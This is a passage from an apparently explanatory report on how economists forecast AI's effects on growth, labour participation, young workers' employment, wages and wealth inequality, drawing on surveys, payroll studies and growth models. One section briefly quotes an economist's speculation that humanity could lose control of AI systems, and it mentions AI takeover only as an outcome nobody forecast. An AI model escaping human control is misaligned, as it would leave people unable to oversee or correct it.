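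The main argument about participation was over whether new jobs would replace the lost ones. Economists stressed, more than the other groups did, that some people would give up looking for work because their skills had become obsolete. On wealth, they wrote mostly about income shifting from labour to capital and about who would own the AI infrastructure and intellectual property. The survey does not address market power more directly than this.

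Some economists raised existential risk without being asked about it. "Extreme outcomes in the rapid scenario" was one of the six most frequent themes in what economists wrote about GDP, and it covered existential risk, political upheaval and social unrest. One economist wrote that "humanity could lose control" of AI systems or of global stability, and that this might destroy most of human civilisation and reduce GDP growth to zero. The analysis has no separate count for each topic, so it's impossible to tell how many economists mentioned existential risk.

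The growth forecasts show little sign of this fear. The median low-end forecast for growth in the late 2040s rose from 0.4% with no scenario assumed to 1.0% in the rapid scenario. It should have fallen if economists had thought that rapid AI progress was quite likely to wreck the economy.

But this is weak evidence about extinction. A respondent who gave extinction a 5% chance could leave the low figure almost unchanged, because that figure marks the cutoff for the worst 10% of outcomes. GDP growth is also a poor measure of catastrophe. The economist who imagined the destruction of most of civilisation put growth at zero, a rate that also occurs in ordinary bad years. Karger and colleagues report no forecasts of extinction or an AI takeover.

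### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about economics

Forecasts of AI's economic effects vary enormously. Karger and colleagues concluded that sceptics and enthusiasts among their respondents would still make different economic forecasts if they agreed on what AI will be able to do. They were testing Cunningham's 2025 claim that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

An invented example in their appendix shows what Cunningham's explanation would look like in the data. Forecaster A gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Overall, A expects growth of 4.4% and B about 2.8%. If B also gave rapid progress a 40% chance, B's forecast would rise to about 3.8%, so most of the gap comes from their disagreement about how likely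 rapid progress is.

To see whether the real economists were like this, the researchers combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one. They calculated each economist's forecasts for this combined scenario from the forecasts he or she made with no scenario assumed, the forecasts for the rapid scenario, and the probability he or she gave the rapid scenario. Then they pooled everyone's distributions and divided the total variance, a standard measure of spread, into four parts.

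| Source of the spread | GDP growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Differences between economists about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Differences between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.2% |

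Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between economists. Where economists do disagree, their differences about the economy in a given scenario are more than fifty times as large as their differences about AI.

The number in the last row is tiny because the economists expected rapid progress to change growth so little. Suppose one economist gives the rapid scenario a 7% chance and another gives it 20%, roughly the range of the middle half of the sample. If both think it would add one point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 points. In the invented example, rapid progress added about four to six points, so differences in the odds mattered far more.

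Combining the slow and moderate scenarios exaggerates the result somewhat, because it counts disagreement over whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about economics. The economists disagreed most about the slow scenario, with the middle half giving it a probability between 17% and 60%. But the median growth forecast for 2030 is only 0.6 percentage points higher under moderate progress than under slow progress. A rough calculation suggests that disagreement over slow or moderate progress accounts for one or two percent of the total variance, far too little to make Cunningham's claim hold.

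The result for 2050 is much less reliable, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 but not in the twenty years after. Two economists who both assume slow progress to 2030 can hold opposite views about AI in 2040, and the method would again count that as a disagreement about economics. Most of the 39.7% for participation in 2050 comes from the combined slow and moderate case, where views about later AI can differ most.

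Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have imagined different things when they read the same scenario. They think this problem is small because those who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. They also accept that their sample and scenarios may not capture the most extreme expectations in the industry. Cunningham's explanation could therefore hold for the public argument between AI companies and sceptical economists, even though it fails for economists' forecasts of 2030.

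### Which policies they supported

The economists in the survey said whether the United States should adopt each of six policies. Retraining for displaced workers had the most support, with 71.8% in favour and 19.9% opposed. More generous unemployment insurance had 62.3% support, and a universal basic income of $1,000 a month had 37.4%.

Only 13.7% of the economists supported a guaranteed federal job for any adult who wants one, compared with 57.1% of the public. Yet the economists had predicted that this policy would raise participation more than any other, by two points in 2030 in the rapid scenario. They evidently cared about more than keeping people in work, or thought a job guarantee would be a bad way to do that.

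These answers are consistent with economists taking displacement seriously and expecting ordinary policies to be adequate. But they judged each policy without assuming any scenario, so most of them presumably had slow or moderate progress in mind. Several wrote that rapid progress might overwhelm retraining programmes, because AI would improve faster than people could learn new skills.

One of the six policies, a "Manhattan Project for AI", bears indirectly on catastrophic risk. Under it, the government would spend 0.4% of GDP a year, or about $120 billion, on speeding up AI research and infrastructure. Karger and colleagues report that 55.8% of economists supported it. People who thought advanced AI had a substantial chance of killing everyone would be unlikely to want it sooner, unless they feared another country developing it first. None of the policies aimed to make AI safer or slow it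 down, so the survey did not measure how much economists would give up to reduce that risk.

### Who answered

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 (about 3%) completed the survey. They removed 26 who did not meet their criteria. People willing to spend a working day on forecasts about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, though that could make them either more excited or more sceptical.

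The researchers had hoped to survey 50 well-known economists. They invited every living winner of the Nobel prize in economics and all current and former members of the Clark Center's American panel, but only two took part. Of the other 67 respondents, 24 work on AI and 43 on growth and technology. The survey and the Clark Center polls are therefore nearly independent evidence about different parts of the profession. That gives some weight to their shared finding that economists expect lower labor force participation rather than mass unemployment.

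The respondents were also younger and more often European than the economists invited, and had fewer publications in leading journals. The researchers gave more weight to answers from groups that were under-represented by experience and continent. This made the participation forecasts for 2050 noticeably more pessimistic but otherwise changed little. Weighting cannot correct for differences in opinion between respondents and non-respondents of the same age and continent.

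Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving and a major funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI, paid for the study. If its interests had influenced the results, the forecasts would probably have been more dramatic.

The questionnaire's design may have had the opposite effect. It displayed historical data prominently beside each question, and the researchers suggest that respondents may have stuck too closely to it. Someone who has just seen forty years of growth between 0% and 5% may hesitate to enter 15%. This could have affected forecasts for the rapid scenario most, since that scenario has no historical precedent.

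In February 2026, LEAP, the recurring panel of AI experts and forecasters, included a shorter version of the survey, and 54 economists answered. Their median probability for the rapid scenario was 20%, twice that of the original sample, but their median forecasts for 2050 in that scenario were almost the same as before, at 4% growth and 55% participation.

### AI progress since the survey closed

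Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress over the past two years. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own as a LEAP panellist, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

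The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

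Forecasters' record looks better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median survey forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 points.

Forecasts can also be too bullish. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%.

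Progress then seems to have sped up again. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes its writer's mid-January forecast of how long a software task AI would be able to handle by the end of the year. By early March, the forecast already looked too cautious.

The economists' odds for 2030 now look too low as well, at least for mental work. The strongest models are already close to the slow scenario's standard for software, with four years left, and in mathematics AI is well beyond what that scenario describes. The moderate and rapid scenarios also require capable robots, and maths and coding scores are not evidence of progress in robotics.

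Ruling out the slow scenario would change the economists' forecasts only modestly. If the other two scenarios kept their relative odds, the probability of the rapid scenario would rise from 14% to 23%. Averaging the economists' medians for those two scenarios gives growth of about 3% in the late 2040s instead of 2.5%, and participation of about 56.5% in 2050 instead of 58.3%. Even certainty about rapid progress would raise the growth forecast only to 3.5%. The low probability they give explosive growth therefore depends on how they think the economy would respond to such AI, which progress in mathematics and software doesn't test.

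Adoption is a more relevant test, because slow adoption was the economists' main reason for expecting modest growth. The median economist expected workers to use generative AI in about 10% of working hours by 2030, up from 3.35% in 2024. According to Todd, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. If the two measures are comparable and adoption continues at the same pace, it could reach the economists' 2030 level around the end of 2027.

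Faster adoption has not yet had a visible effect on the wider economy. Most forecasters predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right about this.

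## The dispute over whether AI is taking young workers' jobs

AI has had no clear effect on total employment, but it may already be hurting young workers in some occupations. Since late 2022, jobs for Americans in their early twenties have become scarcer in the occupations where AI can do the most, such as programming and customer service, while employment of older people in the same occupations has held up. Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused. Their studies are the best evidence so far on whether AI has begun displacing workers on a scale that matters.

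### How automation can raise or lower employment

Most economists who study automation start from the task model of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks that people or machines could do. As del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues explain in *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the field, the effect on employment depends on three things:

- **Displacement.** Machines take over some tasks, so each unit of output needs less human work.
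- **The productivity effect.** Production gets cheaper, so customers buy more of this product or of others, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines can't do.
- **New tasks.** The technology creates work that didn't exist before.

Suppose a translation industry sells 1,000 documents a week. Each document takes ten one-hour tasks at $30 an hour, so it costs $300. Then AI takes over four of the tasks for $5 each. A document now costs $200 and needs six hours of human work.

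| Situation | Documents sold | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| With AI, same sales | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| With AI, sales up by half | 1,500 | 9,000 |
| With AI, sales doubled | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| With AI, sales up by half, plus one new task | 1,500 | 10,500 |

The new task in the last row is an hour spent adapting each document to local readers, which customers think is worth the extra $30. Without this task, sales would have to rise by two-thirds to keep all the translators busy.

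Work can also appear elsewhere in the economy. If document sales don't change, customers save $100,000 a week. If they spend that money on other things and 60% of it goes to workers who earn $30 an hour, it pays for 2,000 hours of work, half the hours the translators lost. But if AI had cost $29 a task, the translators would have lost just as many hours and customers would have saved almost nothing. AI that is only slightly cheaper than people can therefore be worse for workers than AI that is much cheaper. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to watch them. Output per worker rises, but the shop creates too little new work to employ the other three.

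AI does the same four tasks in every row after the first, but employment ranges from 40% lower to 20% higher, which is why economists treat displacement and unemployment as separate questions. The model compares the economy before and after a change, so it is less useful for studying the adjustment in between. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that displaced workers can spend a long time unemployed or find that their skills don't fit the available jobs.

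### The American payroll data

The dispute began with *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen released in August 2025 and revised a year later. They used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", a rating of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could greatly speed up.

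In the first version, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. The revision puts the gap at 19%, but it uses a different method, under which the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

In the newer calculation, young workers' employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, and rose by 10% in the other three. Dividing 89 by 110 gives 0.81, so employment in the exposed groups was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. About half of that gap comes from growth in the other jobs, and young workers' total employment fell by only 2%.

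Three details make AI a plausible cause. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms have hired fewer young people rather than laying more of them off. And the declines are concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude instead of using it for help with their own work. A general slowdown in hiring would not obviously produce that last pattern.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at the firms in their sample grew by about 6%, and by 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The young workers affected are too few to change national figures much. Atkinson and Yamco, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculated that the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points if the whole decline in employment among young, highly exposed workers had turned into unemployment.

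### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

The main rival explanation is that the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Citing their paper, Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) reports that new workers usually suffer most when hiring slows. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* also gives the business cycle the largest role, but attributes a meaningful share of young workers' losses to growing demand for AI skills.

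To test whether interest rates explain the gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to rates. Their estimate of the gap barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it could miss an effect on office work.

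Over-hiring by technology firms during the pandemic is a weaker explanation. Those firms expanded rapidly and then cut back, but the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude them or all computer occupations. The researchers also followed a smaller set of firms back to 2018. Young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, lost that gain by November 2022, and has since fallen about 17 points further, which a return to the earlier level would not explain.

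Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimate from 18 points to 9, which is hard to distinguish from zero. But the adjustment might remove part of AI's real effect, because language models are especially good at the textbook knowledge students learn in college.

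The ADP firms may also be unrepresentative. In a large Census Bureau survey, the gap that opened between 2022 and 2024 was about 2 points and could have been zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The two sources match closely in professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The decline in entry-level office jobs therefore looks well supported, but the national decline could be much smaller than 19%. The original 13% estimate came from comparisons within firms, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that such estimates have become more sensitive to how they process the data.

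Government payroll records provide some support for the claim that AI is taking young workers' jobs. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the fifth of industries and states most exposed to AI fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mostly because firms hired fewer of them. But hiring dropped immediately, which counts against the AI explanation because few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months.

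Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, applied today's exposure ratings to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and the years after them. Young workers' employment in exposed industries fell by 15% to 18% in those periods relative to older workers and less exposed industries, compared with about 16% in the recent period. So a decline of this size can happen without generative AI. But older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier periods, and they apparently haven't this time.

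### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

Exposure ratings measure what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a particular employer uses it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measured actual use by surveying 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations, including software development, customer support and teaching. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared how chatbot adopters and non-adopters fared before and after ChatGPT appeared.

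A study of Danish workers found no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or recorded hours, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. Young Danes' employment in exposed occupations had declined, as in the United States, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut young workers more than other workplaces had.

This is the strongest evidence against the simple story that firms adopt AI and then stop hiring beginners. But the records end in December 2024, before AI could do long tasks on its own, so they can't show how that ability affects hiring. Comparing workplaces also can't detect a change that affects all of them, such as employers holding off on hiring because they expect AI to do the work later.

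In the Danish survey, about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI programmes said AI had given them entirely new work, such as checking its output, compared with 8% at workplaces without such programmes. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Some employers may have responded to AI by rearranging work rather than cutting it.

In the United States, by contrast, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that firms adopting AI slowed their hiring of junior staff. They identified adopters from job advertisements that mention AI skills, but Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such advertisements show who uses chatbots. Both findings could still be right, because a firm that recruits AI specialists may be automating far more of its work than one that only encourages its staff to use a chatbot.

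In another Dallas Fed study, *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis found that the extra pay for experience has been rising in occupations exposed to AI. According to Fortune (2026), he said that wages and employment should both fall if AI were simply automating jobs. He argues that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from books and makes practical experience more valuable. But anything that reduced demand for beginners, including high interest rates or weaker graduates, would raise the premium on experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay growth by age or exposure to AI, though their data exclude bonuses and shares.

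AI has probably contributed to the decline in entry-level office hiring, but no study has established how much of it AI explains.

### What a finding of "no effect" leaves open

Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear relationship between occupations' exposure to AI and unemployment up to August 2025, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*. This is good evidence against a large wave of layoffs, but weaker evidence about beginners, because official surveys classify unemployed people by their last job and so don't assign an occupation to graduates who have never had one.

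Small effects are also hard to detect in these data. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, asked what would have happened if employers had turned all the time saved by AI into job cuts. From late 2024 to mid-2026, American workers used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. In a workforce of about 160 million, that saving amounts to between 2 million and 3.5 million jobs.

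Meng and Chen reran a Budget Lab comparison of employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI. The result was consistent with no job losses, but also, just barely, with employers cutting employment by the full number of hours AI saved. Their calculation assumes that the time people spend using AI rises in proportion to their occupation's exposure, which nobody has confirmed. The comparison still shows how much displacement could be happening without appearing in the usual statistics.

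### Layoffs and unemployment in late 2026

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and employers cut 6,000 jobs overall that month, HRD America reported. The investment bank Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies have blamed on AI since May 2023, and 319,000 construction jobs from building data centres, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Those layoffs average about 5,000 a month, while US employers let well over a million people go in an ordinary month. In October 2026 companies attributed only about 1,200 layoffs to AI, Wilkins reported in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (2026).

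The layoff count could be too high or too low. Brookings warned in a review of the research that a chief executive may find it less embarrassing to blame AI for layoffs than to admit having hired too many people. But the count misses jobs lost through reduced hiring, which is where the payroll studies found displacement. Jobs building data centres don't cancel the losses, since few marketing or customer-service workers can move into construction, and much of that work will end when the centres are finished.

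### Two small polls

In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* published the views and predictions of 16 prominent economists on AI and work. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor were among them, according to MIT's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026). Both also sit on the Clark Center's American panel, so the Journal's results aren't fully independent evidence about the profession. With only 16 people, each answer counts for about six percentage points, so the economists' arguments are more useful than the totals.

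Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search company, surveyed 120 economists and labour-market experts in July, though several of the AI questions drew only between 70 and 100 answers. Over the following year, 52% expected AI to be at least a mild drag on US employment, 35% expected a net gain and 13% expected no effect. Most (57%) expected AI to push down the wages of college-educated workers, while 34% expected this for workers without a degree. Over the previous year, 61% had become more concerned that AI could displace graduates.

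Even so, the panel's average forecast for unemployment at the end of 2026 was only 4.4%. The members evidently expected the drag to be small, or to show up in wages and in who gets hired. They put software development near the top of both the list of occupations AI would shrink most and the list of those it would expand most. In terms of the task model, they agreed that AI would take over coding tasks but disagreed about how much more software customers would buy.

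The Indeed poll is consistent with the Clark Center's May 2026 vote, in which far more economists expected lower pay for skilled workers than expected higher unemployment. The Indeed poll covered only one year, so it provides little evidence about the long run.

### Why displacement remains a leading concern

Economists who see little damage so far can still expect a lot of it later, because generative AI took up only about 6% of working hours in mid-2026. Goldman estimates that AI could displace one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026). The large fall in labour force participation that economists forecast for the rapid scenario is for 2050, so current data can't test it.

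A stable job market in a growing economy may also be weak evidence that AI won't displace workers. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have historically concentrated automation layoffs in recessions. If they do so again, AI's effect on jobs could go unnoticed for years and then appear in a recession, when displaced workers have the fewest alternatives.

The losses are also large for the workers who suffer them. Workers who lose AI-exposed jobs take about five weeks longer to find a new one, and those aged 35 and over do worst, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. Older workers who lose their jobs have more to lose than young people, who are less likely to be hired in the first place. Research cited by Brookings also shows that American states hit by a slump tend to end up with permanently fewer jobs than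 they would otherwise have had. An economist who cares about concentrated losses can rank displacement high even while expecting total employment to recover.

Brookings also suggests that the issue gets attention partly because researchers and journalists work in highly exposed occupations and can easily imagine losing their own jobs.

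## Models of wages and wealth when machines can do all work

Economists use models to study what would happen to pay if machines could do every job, because payroll records from an economy in which AI takes up about 6% of working hours can't show this. Most of the models assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can. In all the main models, total output rises, often very fast, but their results for wages differ. Some also leave out who owns the machines, which matters more to most households than the wage.

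The worry is two centuries old. Paul Krugman recounts how David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery and concluded that it could lower wages while making the country richer. Economists still debate whether he was right about early 19th-century Britain.

### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break all work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Their model then works as follows:

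1. At any moment machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, and that level rises steadily as computing improves.
2. Machines and people are equally good at the automated tasks. Only people can do the rest.
3. Output needs every task, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, so the scarcest tasks hold output back.
4. Wages adjust until everyone has work. Displacement therefore appears as lower pay and never as unemployment.

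Automation's productivity effect raises wages here by freeing people for the tasks that limit output, while displacement lowers them by crowding the same number of people into fewer tasks. This table shows the results of Korinek and Suh's formula for an invented economy with nine machines per worker and an elasticity of 0.5.

| Tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
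| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 68% | 6.5 | 4.3 | 67% |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% or more | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Wages more than quadruple and then return to their starting level, although output never falls. Once machines can do 90% of tasks, nine machines do those tasks and one worker does the remaining 10%, which machines still cannot do. Human work is then no longer scarcer than machine work, and from that point on a worker earns exactly what a machine earns.

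The table keeps the number of machines fixed, but automation makes machines more profitable, so people build more of them. With nineteen machines per worker, human work would stay scarce until 95% of tasks were automated. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Suppose machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, a rate of 1% gives long-run wage growth of 2% a year. Faster automation raises wage growth up to a rate of 9%, at which wages grow by 18% a year. At 15%, wage growth drops to 6% while output grows by 18%. Above 18%, investment can't keep up, and wages collapse and then stagnate.

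They simulated four paths:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks a year, without end | Grow about 2% a year, almost in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

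In the two AGI scenarios, wages end up about 64% below their starting level in the simulations, while output eventually grows by 18% a year. The scenarios' dates for AGI come from a 2023 guess by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that it was 5 to 20 years away. Nobody has measured how difficult the full range of human tasks is for machines, so the simulations illustrate possibilities and aren't forecasts. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises them, concludes that governments need policies they can change quickly.

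Korinek and Suh's results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first concerns whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. If they do, full automation arrives and wages collapse however much people save. If there are always harder tasks, wages can rise forever, provided automation is slow enough. The second is that technology never creates new basic tasks, the smallest units of work. Korinek and Suh argue that a new job such as writing prompts for a chatbot only recombines things people could already do, like defining a goal and checking a result. This assumption removes one of the ways work recovers in Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model.

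Several extensions change the outcome. If a tenth of income goes to a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Automating research can instead make wages grow again. A government could also hold back automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would need to start in about year 14. Wages would then keep growing, but the country would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had.

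### Restrepo's case that wages need not collapse

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo of Yale reaches a more hopeful conclusion about wages and a bleaker one about the labour share. He assumes that computing power keeps growing and that AGI could do any job given enough of it. In his model, machines eventually take over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science. People may keep some other work, perhaps in hospitality or the arts.

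Computing power is never free in this model, so a worker's wage equals the value of the computing power a machine would need to do the same job. If replacing each of 100 workers would take one unit of computing power, and each unit produces one unit of output, then each worker earns one unit of output.

| Computing power | Total output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
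| 9,900 | 10,000 | 1 | 1% |

The wage stays the same while labour's share of income falls to almost nothing. Pay is also limited in jobs that machines never take over, because firms would automate those jobs if the pay rose above the cost of the computing power. The labour share could take a long time to fall. Restrepo cites estimates, the latest from 2023, that all the world's computers together could match between a thousand and a hundred thousand human brains.

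Restrepo also argues that workers' total pay can't fall below its level before AGI. If it did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce and be better off. The argument applies only to the total, so some workers' pay could still fall sharply. It also assumes that human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land or energy, it would have to outbid the AGI economy for them.

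That condition largely reconciles the two models. In the nine-machine example the wage falls from 4.3 to 1, which is what a worker would earn with no machines, so Restrepo's guarantee still holds. He starts from an economy without computing power, in which labour produces everything. Today's workers owe much of their pay to the machines they already use, and they couldn't take those machines into a zone of their own for free. Wages could therefore fall far below their current level without contradicting his proof.

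Wages during the transition also depend on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If the limit is knowing how to automate a job, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay, while those whose jobs can't yet be automated earn large temporary premiums.

### Three measures of inequality

Korinek and Suh's model contains one representative household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, that household gets richer, because its income from capital rises by more than its wages fall. To study inequality, economists have to specify who owns what. They can then measure three things: the labour share, income inequality (differences in what households receive in a year) and wealth inequality (differences in what they own).

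In a hypothetical economy, ten households each earn the same wage. One owns 60% of the capital, eight own 5% each and one owns nothing. AI then doubles total income and cuts wages by a third.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 60 | 40 |
| Income of the household with no capital | 60 | 40 |
| Income of the median household | 80 | 120 |
| Income of the richest household | 300 | 1,000 |
| Labour share | 60% | 20% |
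| Richest household's share of income | 30% | 50% |
| Richest household's share of wealth | 60% | 60% |

The median household gains 50% even though its wage falls. Income inequality rises sharply. Wealth inequality doesn't change at first, but it would soon rise if the richest household saved most of its extra income. The surveyed economists also forecast a richer median household and a much lower labour share if AI progresses rapidly.

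The labour share alone can also mislead. If all ten households owned equal amounts of capital, it could go to zero without anyone falling behind. It could also stay fairly high because a few star performers earned fortunes. According to the newsletter Platypus Economics, the labour share in the United States is already the lowest on record, at 54 cents of each dollar of income, after decades at between 62 and 65 cents.

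### "Capital in the 22nd Century"

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in late December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel examine what happens to ownership after full automation. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because rich people save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because when the rich accumulated more machines, there weren't enough workers to use them, so returns fell and wages rose. If machines needed no workers, accumulating more of them would no longer lower returns and raise wages in this way.

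Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and every kind of capital did equally well, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. But the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes, which would gain little from automation, while the Gini coefficient for company shares is probably well over 0.9. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for income could reach about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

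Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep widening from there. The fastest-growing companies increasingly stay private, which shuts out small investors, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back by working. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been combining underused workers with imported machines. The essay proposes a steep, progressive tax on capital, which all countries would have to impose together because robot factories could move anywhere. They have little hope that this will happen. In a note promoting the essay, Patel wrote, "We don't see an obvious solution to this problem" (Trammell and Patel).

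### The economists' replies

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise a great deal but not that it must approach 100%. Albrecht points out that capital grows without limit only if each new machine always earns enough to cover its loss of value and to persuade people to save. If savers want 3% a year and fast progress makes AI hardware lose 30% of its value a year, machines have to earn 33% a year forever. Otherwise investment levels off, perhaps with capital taking 70% or 80% of income.

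This is a good objection to the essay's endpoint, but it weakens the main claim less. Even a capital share of 80% would be about twice the highest levels on record, and with ownership as concentrated as it is now, incomes would be extremely unequal. The objection also depends on how productive machines become. Korinek and Suh assume that each unit of capital produces half its own value a year once labour is no longer scarce. With depreciation of 30% instead of their 10%, long-run growth in their model would fall from 18% to 8% a year, but capital would still accumulate without limit. Slower investment would also hurt workers, because a slower pace of automation would then be enough to make wages collapse.

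Another reply is that people will always want some things from other people. Trammell himself considered this in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose machine-made goods can give a person up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made ones at most one. Once everyone has so many machine-made goods that doubling them adds almost nothing, people spend nearly all their money on human-made ones, such as concerts. The labour share could then rise towards 100%, even though the taste for human work seems weak.

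He doubts this will happen. Other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts. Some machine-made goods may never lose their appeal, including extra years of life and weapons that have to be better than a rival's. Watching a human performer also takes time that a person could spend on better machine-made entertainment. Wages in the whole American arts, entertainment and recreation sector are currently less than 0.6% of GDP. So the argument for a high labour share depends on tastes that nobody can observe yet.

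The sharpest disagreement is about taxes. Albrecht argues that a capital tax would fall on workers. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax and the government takes half, machines must earn 10% before tax. People stop building machines that earn less, and workers with fewer machines produce and earn less. This effect is stronger the easier it is to build and move capital, and both are very easy in Trammell and Patel's own scenario.

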